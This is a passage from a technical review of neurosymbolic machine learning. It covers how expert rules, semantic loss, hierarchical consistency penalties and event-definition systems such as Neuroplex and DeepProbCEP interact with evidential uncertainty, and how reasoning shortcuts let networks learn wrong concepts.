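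Written rules would have the advantage that they can leave some inputs uncovered. A tree divides up the whole range of the training data, so some leaf fires for every input within that range. If a person writes rules for stop signs and yield signs but none for circular signs, a circular sign gets full ignorance. However, written rules can overlap, and they would then count the same evidence twice.

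*DeepWeave* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting network attacks, also allows either expert-written or learned rules. A rule might be that many connection attempts with few completed connections indicate a flooding attack. The system treats the neural network and the rules as separate sources that may conflict, and the designer chooses whether they must agree or one takes priority. Saad and colleagues generated the rules for their tests automatically, because expert knowledge is rarely available in the probabilistic form the system needs. They then removed by hand any rules that depended on quirks of the recorded data.

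With 50 labelled packets per type of attack, the rules raised the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, from 0.632 to 0.924. The false alarm rate fell from 7.5% to 0.8%. This is good evidence that rules can make up for missing labels, at least for attacks in the training data. But the network outputs ordinary probabilities rather than amounts of evidence, so it can still be confidently wrong about unfamiliar traffic.

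### Neuro-LENS: people choose the attributes

By contrast, *Neuro-LENS* (Murtas, Boeva and Tsiporkova) has people choose the attributes and uses labelled data to determine which class each attribute supports. In one application, the system detects abandoned bags in surveillance images. Two pretrained networks find the people and bags and estimate their depth, and the system then checks 11 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a bag overlaps a person.

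An attribute is a "possibility condition" for a class if at least one training image of that class has it, and a "necessity condition" if only images of that class have it. The belief in a class is the number of its necessity conditions that the new image meets, divided by the total number of its possibility conditions. The plausibility of the class is the number of its possibility conditions that the image meets, divided by the same total.

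For PETS2006, a collection of 1,325 images from a train station, "abandoned" has seven possibility conditions. Two of them are also necessity conditions. One requires a distance of more than 0.5 between the bag and the nearest person, and the other requires more than 0.75. An image with a distance of 0.6 and no overlap meets six of the seven conditions, including one necessity condition. The belief in "abandoned" is therefore 1/7 = 0.14, and its plausibility is 6/7 = 0.86. "Not abandoned" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 5/9 = 0.56.

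If an image meets no necessity condition, the system outputs "none of known". It made no mistakes on the images it did classify, but it left unclassified 23% of the abandoned bags in PETS2006 and half of the images in AVS2007, which has only 161. Both collections consist of video frames, which Murtas and colleagues split at random, so training and test images could be nearly identical. "None of known" means only that the attributes are ambiguous, and they did not test the system on unfamiliar inputs.

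A more basic problem with the definition of a necessity condition is that an attribute found in only one training image becomes a necessity condition for that image's class, because there is no counterexample. Scarce data can then produce certainty where an evidential method should report ignorance. This may have affected a second application, which predicted failures in more than 23,000 Scania trucks from their technical specifications and sensor data. The attributes included combinations of two or three specifications, many of which could be rare. Murtas and colleagues found that belief did little to separate failing trucks from healthy ones, which they attributed to the limited information in the specifications.

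The combined system was 93.3% accurate on the truck data, compared with 88.2% for the best earlier network in the comparison. But 97.3% of the trucks in the dataset's validation set were healthy, so if the comparison used the same proportions, labelling every truck "healthy" would have been more accurate than either.

### Expert knowledge without rules

Experts can also influence which patterns a network detects without stating any rule. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Expert Knowledge Constraints*, using an evidential network that identifies sleep stages from brain signals. Specialists recognise these stages by characteristic waves, such as slow waves of about one cycle per second. The first layer of the network therefore contains only Gabor filters, which detect short bursts of a wave. Training adjusts the timing, length and frequency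 of each burst but can't turn it into another kind of pattern. Some of the trained filters matched waves that specialists use.

The network processes the signal in two forms, as a raw wave and as a chart of its frequencies, and produces separate evidence from each. According to Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Trusted Multi-view Classification Framework with Hierarchical Opinion Aggregation*, methods of this kind mostly follow a 2021 paper by Han and colleagues, which combined such "views" with Dempster's rule. Here that would risk double counting, because both views come from the same signal. Liang and colleagues use a kind of averaging instead. If the views have uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the combined uncertainty is

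u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

Averaging two views that each have an uncertainty of 0.4 leaves the uncertainty at 0.4, whereas Dempster's rule would reduce it to 0.16 if they agreed. The drawback of averaging is that it doesn't reduce the uncertainty even when truly independent sources agree.

Liang and colleagues also changed the uncertainty measure, because vacuity ignores how the evidence is divided among classes. Evidence of (4, 1, 1, 1, 0) and evidence of (2, 2, 2, 1, 0) both give a vacuity of 0.42. Their measure gives about 0.54 for the first and 0.55 for the second, so the more evenly divided evidence counts as slightly more uncertain. This mixes conflict into a number meant to measure missing evidence. Using dissonance to measure conflict would have kept the two separate.

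On three sleep datasets, the network's accuracy was between 81.4% and 85.0%, at most 0.6 percentage points above the best rival. Its uncertainty rose when Liang and colleagues added strong noise to the signals, but they didn't test it on unfamiliar classes. Averaging would not prevent a misfiring rule from creating confidence, either. For the octagonal wall clock, the network's uncertainty is 1 and the rule's is 0.17, and the formula combines them into 0.29.

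## Penalising belief that breaks a rule: a hierarchical image classifier

The rule "eight sides means stop" misfired on the wall clock because it acted on every new image. A rule can instead act only during training. The designer writes a penalty that grows as the network's outputs break the rule, and training minimises

ordinary loss + w × penalty

where w sets how much the rule matters. When the system is in use, the rule adds no evidence and nothing checks it. Any effect it has is already in the network's weights.

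### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed an early penalty of this kind for ordinary networks. It treats each output as the probability that a statement is true, and asks how likely the rule is to hold if each statement is drawn independently:

semantic loss = −log (total probability of the combinations that satisfy the rule)

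Take the rule "if stop sign then eight-sided", and suppose a network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and "eight-sided" 0.4.

| Stop sign? | Eight-sided? | Probability | Rule holds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 0.36 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.54 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.04 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.06 | Yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.46, so the loss is 0.78. Raising "eight-sided" to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.09, and lowering "stop sign" to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.06. Either change lowers the penalty, even if it is the wrong one, so a network can satisfy a rule through a wrong concept. This matters more when there are few labels.

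Fuzzy logic could also provide the penalty, but its values depend on how the rule is worded, whereas semantic loss depends only on which combinations the rule allows. With the product t-norm, for example, if "red" is 0.6 true, "red and red" is only 0.36 true. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the rule "exactly one class is correct", the value stayed within 0.01 of 1 whatever the network predicted, so it provided almost no training signal.

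The "exactly one" rule is useful because it applies to images without labels. For two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the semantic loss is 0.65. It falls to 0.20 for 0.9 and 0.1, in either order, so training pushes the network towards a single class. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, adding this loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With labels for every digit, it made no difference. If the unlabelled collection contained letters, the loss would also reward confident digit labels for them, whereas training on outliers penalises confident labels for unfamiliar inputs.

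Xu and colleagues also tried two harder rules. In one task, the network had to mark the edges of the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid, and the rule was that the marked edges must form a path between the right two points. In the other, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, and the rule was that the output must be a valid ranking. The table's last column is the second divided by the first.

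| Task | Output obeys the rule | Output is entirely right | Right, among outputs that obey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, no penalty | 7.0% | 5.6% | 80% |
| Grid, with penalty | 69.9% | 28.5% | 41% |
| Sushi, no penalty | 2.7% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Sushi, with penalty | 55.3% | 13.6% | 25% |

The penalty made the network five times as likely to find the correct path. It also taught the network to produce valid paths that were wrong, so a valid path was less likely to be correct than it was without the penalty, when the network rarely produced one unless it had found the correct path. This comparison is uncertain because the 80% comes from only about 22 test grids.

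### Layers that cannot break the rule

Even with the penalty, 30% of the grid outputs broke the rule. A designer who can't accept that can build the rule into the network's last layer. Konstantinov and Utkin (2024), in *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, illustrate this with two species, the red-headed woodpecker and the European green woodpecker. Their network would also predict the colour of the head (red or green) and the shape of the bill (chisel, dagger or all-purpose), so there are 12 combinations of species, colour and shape. The expert's rule is that a bird with a red head and a dagger or all-purpose bill is a red-headed woodpecker. This excludes two combinations, so the last layer is a softmax over the other ten. The probability of a species is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that contain it.

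The number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 yes-or-no concepts would already give about a million. For such cases, Konstantinov and Utkin turn each rule into an inequality that the separate probabilities must satisfy. For the woodpeckers it is

P(red-headed woodpecker) + P(green head) + P(chisel bill) ≥ 1

The experiment used 5,000 MNIST digits coloured white or blue, with two classes defined by colour and by whether the digit was odd or even. The layer with the rule did better than a plain classifier when few images had labels, but the advantage almost disappeared when half of them did. The rule had generated the labels, so it had no exceptions. The experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs.

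No input can make such a network break its rule, so the rule holds even for unfamiliar inputs, which a penalty can't guarantee. But this guarantee covers only the rule. Given a photo of a car, the woodpecker network would still have to divide all its probability among ten kinds of woodpecker, each with a permitted head and bill.

### From beliefs to masses

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification*, Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2026) returned to a penalty but applied it to belief masses, which can express ignorance. Their classifier gives each photo a fine label, such as "maple", and a coarse one, such as "tree". The rule is that the two labels must fit the dataset's hierarchy, in which every fine class belongs to one coarse class. Labelling a photo "maple" and "fish" would break it.

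This classifier is a random-set network, which outputs a belief for each of a selected family of sets of classes, known as focal sets. Unlike a Dirichlet network, it has no units of evidence and no vacuity. A hundred classes have about 10³⁰ possible sets, so Kilicdere and colleagues use the training photos to select the focal sets. A pretrained image network with fixed weights converts the photos into features, and a clustering algorithm groups photos with similar features. The classes that occur in a cluster form a focal set, so a cluster of maple and oak photos gives {maple, oak}. They also make each single class a focal set and leave out very large sets.

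Suppose the network receives a photo of a maple and outputs a belief of 0.6 for {maple}, 0.1 for {oak} and 0.9 for {maple, oak}. The belief in a set includes the belief in its parts, so the mass on the pair is what remains after subtracting them:

m({maple, oak}) = 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2

"Maple" keeps 0.6 and "oak" keeps 0.1, and the last 0.1 goes to the full set. To get ordinary probabilities, the classifier divides each mass equally among the classes in its set. "Maple" gets 0.6 + 0.2/2 + 0.1/100 = 0.701, and "oak" gets 0.201.

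For a set A of any size, the published formula is

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) Bel(B), summed over the focal sets B inside A

This works only if the family includes all the smaller sets inside A. If it contains {maple, oak, willow} but none of the three pairs, a network that is certain of "maple" would give the three-class set a mass of 2 instead of the correct 0. The beliefs may also be inconsistent. For example, a belief of 0.5 in {maple, oak} would have given the pair a mass of −0.2. Two penalties in the loss discourage negative masses and masses that sum to more than one.

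The training target is a more serious problem. It is a belief of 1 for every set that contains the correct class and 0 for every other set. If photos are equally likely to show a maple or an oak, the outputs that minimise this part of the loss are 0.5 for {maple}, 0.5 for {oak} and 1 for {maple, oak}, so the mass on the pair is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The same happens with any larger set, because its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. A perfectly trained network would therefore output ordinary probabilities and give no mass to sets of more than one class. Mass on {maple, oak} appears when the network falls short of the best fit, or when another part of the loss favours it.

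### Linking the maple to the tree

A second output layer does the same for coarse classes. To compare the two, Kilicdere and colleagues project each fine set onto the coarse level: {maple, oak} becomes {tree}, and {maple, trout} would become {tree, fish}. Every fine set A and coarse set B that overlap after this projection get a score:

score(A, B) = weight of A × weight of B × overlap × T(m(A), μ(m(B)))

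Smaller sets get larger weights. The overlap is the share of A's coarse classes that B contains. The function μ converts the coarse mass into a degree of truth, and T is a t-norm, the fuzzy-logic version of "and". The consistency of the whole output is the sum of these scores divided by the sum of the overlaps, and the penalty is 1 minus the consistency.

Kilicdere and colleagues apply μ only to the coarse mass, because they regard fine classes as crisp and coarse ones as vague. But every maple is a tree, though some photos may well be more typical of "tree" than others. The mass on {tree} measures belief, so applying μ to it treats uncertainty as vagueness.

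Suppose the coarse layer puts a mass of 0.7 on {tree} for the maple photo. In the published worked example, which uses roses and tulips, a set's weight is 1 divided by its size, T is the product and μ(x) = exp(−(1 − x)²/2), which turns 0.7 into 0.956. The scores are then:

- {maple} with {tree}: 0.6 × 0.956 = 0.574
- {oak} with {tree}: 0.1 × 0.956 = 0.096
- {maple, oak} with {tree}: ½ × 0.2 × 0.956 = 0.096

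If these were the only focal sets, the consistency would be their average, 0.25, and the penalty 0.75. The full loss combines this penalty with the other terms:

loss on beliefs + α × negative mass + β × excess mass + γ × consistency penalty

Training also adjusts the loss weights α, β and γ. Methods that learn such weights usually include a term that stops them from shrinking to zero, which would otherwise be an easy way to reduce the loss. The published formula has no such term.

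### The penalty on ignorance

Kilicdere and colleagues left the full set out of the consistency score so that the penalty would not apply to ignorance, but the formula still penalises it. The table applies the worked example's settings to other outputs for the same three fine sets.

| Output | Mass on {maple}, {oak}, {maple, oak} | Mass on {tree} | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain of "maple" and of "tree" | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
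| The maple photo | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Certain of "maple", no mass on "tree" | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Complete ignorance | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Complete ignorance gets the highest penalty, higher even than an outright contradiction. The denominator doesn't depend on the masses, so mass on the full set adds nothing to the score. This is true of every t-norm, because combining zero with any value b gives zero. The contradiction gets a lower penalty because this μ gives a coarse class with no mass a degree of truth of 0.61. If μ gave it zero instead, the contradiction would get the same penalty as ignorance.

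The first row also shows that the penalty never reaches zero, contrary to the paper's description. With the hundred single classes of CIFAR-100 in the denominator, it would stay close to 1 even for a perfect output. Training can still reduce the penalty by increasing the mass on "tree" when there is mass on "maple", so the penalty does encourage consistency. But it also encourages the network to commit to an answer, whereas an evidential designer wants it to remain uncommitted on unfamiliar inputs.

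### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Kilicdere and colleagues tested the classifier on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups, and on 45,990 iNaturalist photos of 50 biological families in 20 larger classes. They compared it with a softmax classifier and a random-set network without the link between levels, using the same pretrained image network for all three. The table shows the version with the highest consistency (agreement between the final fine and coarse labels) on CIFAR-100 and the version with the highest fine accuracy on iNaturalist.

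| Data and classifier | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Consistency | Fine calibration error | Coarse calibration error | Fine entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 85.7% | 92.0% | 96.2% | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, random-set | 84.9% | 92.3% | 96.6% | 0.115 | 0.029 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-100, with the link | 86.0% | 92.9% | 97.9% | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.08 |
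| iNaturalist, softmax | 79.0% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.59 |
| iNaturalist, random-set | 79.6% | 97.9% | 98.5% | 0.126 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| iNaturalist, with the link | 85.1% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 0.067 | 0.011 | 0.08 |

The clearest gain is in fine accuracy on iNaturalist. Kilicdere and colleagues trained 18 versions on that dataset, with different t-norms, membership functions and starting procedures. All 18 scored between 80.4% and 85.1%, above both baselines. On CIFAR-100, accuracy barely changed, and consistency in the main results was between 97.3% and 97.9%.

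The fine calibration error on iNaturalist rose to between 0.067 and 0.092 in the main results. Kilicdere and colleagues state in their introduction that it fell from 0.034 to about 0.009, but the figure of about 0.009 belongs to the coarse labels, where the softmax error was 0.014. Fine entropy on iNaturalist fell from 0.59 to about 0.1, though they describe it as higher than the baseline's. The predictions became more concentrated than their accuracy justified. One would expect this from a penalty that discourages ignorance, though the experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect.

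None of the 18 versions removes only the consistency penalty. The closest comparison is between versions with and without a warm-up, which trains on the ordinary loss for five epochs before the penalty starts. On iNaturalist, the warm-up raised fine accuracy in all nine combinations of t-norm and membership function, by 1.7 percentage points on average. Applying the penalty early therefore seems to do some harm, much as Sensoy and colleagues feared with their own penalty. Each version took about 23 hours to train, which Kilicdere and colleagues give as the reason they didn't run more elaborate comparisons.

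### Consistency after the fact

Part of the consistency comes from a correction that the classifier makes after training. If its fine label has a probability above one threshold and the matching coarse class has a probability below another, the classifier replaces its coarse label with the parent of the fine one. It would label the maple photo "tree" even if the coarse layer had given "flower" a slightly higher probability.

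The two baselines did not have this correction. In the appendix, changing only the thresholds raised the consistency of one network trained on CIFAR-100 from 97.2% to 97.9%. The lead over softmax was 1.8 percentage points, so the correction accounts for at least 0.8 of them. Coarse accuracy was 92.9% with either setting and with no correction, so the extra consistency did not make the labels more accurate.

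A plain softmax classifier could easily reach 100% consistency of this kind by discarding its coarse output and looking up the parent of its fine label instead.

### When both labels are wrong

On CIFAR-100, the network gave 14.0% of the test photos the wrong fine label, but its fine and coarse labels disagreed on only 2.1%. So at least 11.9% of the photos, or 85% of the fine mistakes, had a wrong fine label that fitted the coarse one. Many of these would be harmless confusions within a group, such as an oak labelled "maple" and "tree". But the coarse label was wrong on 7.1% of the photos, so on at least 5% the two labels agreed and were both wrong.

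Kilicdere and colleagues did not test unfamiliar inputs in the main experiments or the appendices. They report that the full set received about 5% of the fine mass on CIFAR-100, but this means little without a comparable figure for unfamiliar photos.

Broccoli is not among the CIFAR-100 classes. If the network outputs the same masses for a head of broccoli as for the maple, the consistency score is also the same, because it depends only on the outputs. Agreement between the layers would add little independent evidence, because both use the same 512 features.

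Unfamiliar photos might tend to break the rule, because training enforces the penalty only on familiar photos and nothing requires the two layers to agree on others. None of these studies measured how often the layers disagree on unfamiliar photos. If disagreement is common, it would be a useful warning sign, but the correction after training would sometimes remove it. For example, suppose a photo shows an unfamiliar fruit or vegetable. The coarse layer gives CIFAR-100's fruit and vegetable class a probability of 0.55 and "tree" 0.40, while the fine layer gives "maple" 0.70. With both thresholds at 0.5, the classifier would make the two labels consistent by replacing the correct coarse label with "tree".

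## Training through event rules when labels are few: Neuroplex

The hierarchical classifier had labels for both levels, so its rule only had to make two trained outputs agree. In other tasks, the result of a rule has labels but the concepts in it don't. Suppose a hospital wants to detect nurses who treat one patient and then another without washing their hands in between. This is a complex event, a pattern of simple events that may be minutes apart and separated by unrelated activities such as preparing medication. Recordings of such violations are rare, but hospital staff can write down what counts as one.

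The military research programme DAIS had the same shortage of examples and produced two systems that use a written event definition to make up for missing labels. Both use ordinary softmax networks to recognise the simple events.

### Turning an event definition into a network

Earlier systems applied event rules to the outputs of pretrained networks. That fails if no pretrained network has an output for "treating a patient". Xing, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroplex*, instead train the recognition network through the rule:

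1. A person defines the complex event as a sequence of simple events, with any conditions on time and place. A program called the logical machine checks lists of simple events against this definition.
2. The logical machine labels randomly generated lists with the number of complex events of each type that end at the last item.
3. A small recurrent network, which reads a list item by item, learns to reproduce these counts. Xing and colleagues call it NRLogic. This step needs no recordings.
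4. They freeze NRLogic and feed it the outputs of an untrained recognition network. They then train the recognition network on real recordings, using labels only for the complex events.
5. When the system is in use, the logical machine takes over from NRLogic, because it follows the definition exactly.

Neuroplex needs NRLogic because the logical machine has no gradient to train with. For the event "a 1, then a 3", the recognition network might give the first of two images a probability of 0.6 of being a 1, and the second a probability of 0.5 of being a 3. An exact, differentiable version of the rule would then give an expected count of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 events. If the label is one event, the squared error is 0.49, and its gradient is −0.7 for the first probability and −0.84 for the second, so training raises both. If the label is zero events, training lowers both, even if the first image is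 a 1, and other sequences have to correct that mistake.

The full loss is

λ × semantic loss + (1 − λ) × squared error of the counts

The semantic loss is the "exactly one class" version, and Xing and colleagues set λ to just 0.0001.

### Accuracy and the saving in labels

They tested Neuroplex on three collections that they assembled from shorter recordings or images. The first contains sequences of ten MNIST digits, with four complex events. The second contains 100-second recordings of household sounds, with seven events such as cooking, then eating, then washing dishes. The third uses accelerometer data from eight nurses, joined into ten-minute sequences. Its six events include three hygiene violations, such as changing a diaper and then collecting blood.

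| | Digits | Household sounds | Nursing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex events, Neuroplex | 99.4% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Complex events, same network without the rules | 70.0% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| Simple events, Neuroplex | 98.9% | 89.4% | 77.6% |
| Simple events, same network without the rules | 10.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Simple events, trained directly on their labels | 99.2% | 91.1% | 80% |

The results for simple events are more impressive than those for complex events. Neuroplex was trained without labels for individual digits, sounds or activities, yet it came within 2.4 percentage points of networks trained with them. The accuracy on complex events averages over every event type, including those that didn't occur, so even a useless network can score high. In the nursing test, one baseline scored 78.8% by outputting small fractions that rounded to zero. Xing and colleagues also built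 the nursing sequences from the training recordings and used new recordings only to test the simple activities, so the 100% score on those sequences apparently doesn't cover new recordings.

Neuroplex's advantage over networks without rules grew with sequence length. On one-hour nursing sequences, Neuroplex was 79.6% accurate, while the best alternative was 39.5% accurate.

Xing and colleagues measured how many fewer labels Neuroplex needs on a deliberately easy task, with sequences of three images, three kinds of digit and five complex events. Neuroplex passed 90% with 20 labelled sequences, while a larger network without rules needed more than 10,000 to pass 85%. They conclude that Neuroplex needs about a hundredth of the labels, which is reasonable for tasks like these. But 20 sequences contain only 60 images, and they didn't test how well a network could learn from labels for those 60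 individual digits. The rules also generated all the labels, so there were no exceptions or errors. In a real hospital, the labels people give recordings would sometimes conflict with the hospital's definition of an event.

### Keeping the logic explicit

The programme's other system does not use NRLogic. *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tried an early version on street sounds, and *DeepProbCEP* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2023) developed it further. The user writes the event in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. "Overheating", for example, is defined as two high temperature readings within five time steps. The recognition network supplies the probabilities of the facts. DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog, converts the rule into an arithmetic circuit, a series of sums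 and products that gives the exact probability of the event. Sums and products have gradients, which can be passed back through the rule to train the recognition network.

In the main test, the complex event "k" occurs when the last digit in a window is k and k also appears earlier in it. Trained on only 100 labelled windows, DeepProbCEP could be more accurate than rule-free networks trained on 400,000. The table gives its accuracy with 5,000 labelled windows and how many windows per second each system could process in training.

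| Window length | DeepProbCEP accuracy | DeepProbCEP speed | Neuroplex speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99.3% | 34 | 500 |
| 5 | 97.4% | 13 | 333 |
| 10 | 96.5% | 7 | 143 |
| 15 | 96.2% | 4 | 111 |

DeepProbCEP is slow mainly because it rebuilds the circuit for every training example in every epoch, but it was more reliable than Neuroplex. When Roig Vilamala and colleagues retrained Neuroplex on this task, it recognised about half of the digits or fewer in almost every test with windows of five or less. They point out that almost all earlier tests of Neuroplex had used windows of ten or more, so better tuning might help with shorter ones.

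An explicit rule is also easy to replace. After training on repeated digits, Roig Vilamala and colleagues switched to new events, such as a 0 followed by a 1 with no 9 in between, and doubled the window to ten. Accuracy was 96.3% without retraining. Accuracy was lower on real sounds. With 1,000 labelled windows of street noise, accuracy on complex events fell from 86.6% for windows of two to 64.0% for windows of five, and the network recognised about two thirds of the individual sounds.

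### What an evidential output would add

Neither system outputs amounts of evidence, and neither team tested unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a microphone picks up two sounds outside the ten classes. Even if the softmax spread its probability evenly, giving each class 0.1, an event that needs two particular sounds would get a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An operator would take that to mean the event is almost certainly not happening, even though the system couldn't identify either sound.

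With a Dirichlet output, a vacuity near 1 for both inputs would show that the 0.01 is a guess, provided the logic passed the vacuity along with the probability. But training such a network through a rule would take more than replacing the softmax. The 2018 evidential loss compares each output with a known class, and the simple events here have no labels. Neuroplex's semantic loss also rewards the network for committing to one class for every image, even when the image doesn't clearly belong to one.

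There is another kind of error that vacuity would not reveal, because it affects familiar inputs with plenty of training data.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

When Xing and colleagues removed the semantic loss from Neuroplex, it still got 96.0% of the digit events right but recognised only 70.6% of the digits. Some of that gap comes from the many events that didn't occur. A network can also get every event right while misidentifying all the digits.

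The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR). Each input is a pair of images showing 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The training data has no labels for the individual digits. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 can therefore still predict every XOR label correctly, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

| True digits | Label | Digits as the network reads them | XOR of that reading |
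| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth columns are identical, so the swapped network has the same loss as the correct one. A semantic loss doesn't help either, because it is just as low for a confident wrong digit as for a confident right one. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on this task 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 learned the swapped digits.

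Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It does no harm until someone reuses the concepts. If the rule changes from XOR to "both digits are 1", the swapped network accepts two 0s and rejects two 1s. The main attraction of an explicit rule is that people can replace it without retraining, but this works only if the network has learned the intended concepts. DeepProbCEP could learn them because each label identified the repeated digit. If the labels had recorded only that some digit was repeated, any of the 3,628,800 ways of renaming ten digits would have fitted the data equally well.

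Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) give a driving example of a reasoning shortcut in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. A car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still chooses the right action every time. If engineers reuse that network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, it could drive at pedestrians. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes shortcuts more generally as symbols with the wrong meaning and warns that they can harm performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

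### Checking whether the rules fix the concepts

Designers can check for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) list every assignment of meanings to network outputs that satisfies the rules. If there is only one, the rules allow no shortcut. In their first example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and last, and also the middle two, to sum to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two of these, not the four that Takemura and colleagues report, because the third output must then be 2 and only the 0 and the 3 can still be swapped. Labelling the first or last output as well leaves one assignment.

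Rules can leave concepts ambiguous even when no two concepts can trade places. For example, the rule "the second digit is one more than the first, and 0 follows 2" still holds if every 0 becomes a 1, every 1 becomes a 2 and every 2 becomes a 0, although swapping any two digits breaks it. Checking for ambiguity is coNP-complete in general, so it may take too long for a large set of rules. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed to remove the ambiguity grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives.

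*Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a quicker test. It uses a matrix with one row per class, listing how often that class should occur at each position under each label. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, training can recover the true classes. XOR fails because 0 and 1 occur equally often at both positions under both labels, so their rows are identical. The rule "both digits are 1" passes because a 0 never occurs when the label is 1.

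Other shortcuts merge concepts. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, consider three images whose only supervision is that the first two digits must sum to the third. A network can satisfy this by reading every image as 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that a network can also satisfy "if P then Q" by never detecting P. The remedy studied in that paper is to match outputs to concepts one to one. This rules out the all-zero answer but not the XOR swap, because the swap is also one to one.

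The MNIST-Half benchmark shows how much a one-to-one requirement can matter. It trains on just four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the network reads each image separately, the first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two also hold if it reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both alternatives give two different digits the same reading, so a one-to-one requirement would leave only the correct reading.

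Labelling the concepts is the surest remedy, and a few labels can be enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes an earlier method that combined a semantic loss with prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept. That method avoids shortcuts if the prototypes are distinct enough.

### Why one network can't be unsure in the right way

If nobody can supply the missing labels, the next best thing is a network that shows which concepts are ambiguous. For a 0 followed by a 1, an ideal XOR network would give "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of 0.5 each. The label is 1 in both cases, so the network would give that label a probability of 1.

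Most systems of this kind, including DeepProbLog and the usual form of semantic loss, can't output that. They assume that the concepts in a given input are independent, which greatly reduces the computation the logic needs. If each digit has a probability of 0.5, independence gives each of the four pairs 0.25, and the probability of the correct label drops to 0.5. To predict the label well, the network has to put nearly all its probability on one reading of the digits. van Krieken and colleagues proved that a network with independent concepts can represent the ambiguity only in extremely rare cases. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) also identifies this assumption as the obstacle.

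Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) disagree in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They attribute the tendency to settle on one valid solution to improper use of these methods, not to independence. van Krieken and colleagues reply that the test problem in that paper contained no shortcuts. The XOR calculation is hard to dispute, but it concerns what a network can express. The rules and labels create the shortcut, not independence. Marra and colleagues add that independence is a modelling choice, since Markov logic and several neural systems can represent dependent concepts.

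Dropping the assumption isn't enough, because more flexible networks also tend to converge on one answer. Van Krieken and colleagues gave their XOR network a separate output for each of the four digit pairs and used a loss that favoured equal probabilities for all pairs consistent with the label. The network then learned the labels while still spreading probability across the possible digit pairs. The same design would need ten billion outputs for ten images, each showing one of ten digits.

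### Bears: networks that disagree on purpose

Marconato and colleagues' method, called bears, gets a similar result from several ordinary networks. It trains them one after another, and each new network maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ × KL(new network ‖ average of all networks so far) + γ₂ × entropy of the new network

where the last two terms concern the concepts and the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. Suppose the first XOR network reads the digits correctly. If the second does the same, the KL term is 0. If it swaps the digits, the average is half one reading and half the other, and the term rises to log 2 = 0.69. The second network therefore prefers the swap, which costs nothing in accuracy on the labels. Averaging the two networks' probabilities for whole pairs gives "0, 1" and "1, 0" 0.5 each, as the ideal network would. Each network still treats the digits as independent, but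 their average doesn't.

An ordinary ensemble would probably work for XOR, where about half of the runs learned each reading. Marconato and colleagues tested an ensemble that also encouraged its networks to differ, but without taking the rules into account, and it helped little on MNIST-Half. The table gives DeepProbLog's calibration errors on that dataset. The new sums use the same five digits in combinations that were absent from training.

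| | Label, familiar sums | Digits, familiar sums | Label, new sums | Digits, new sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
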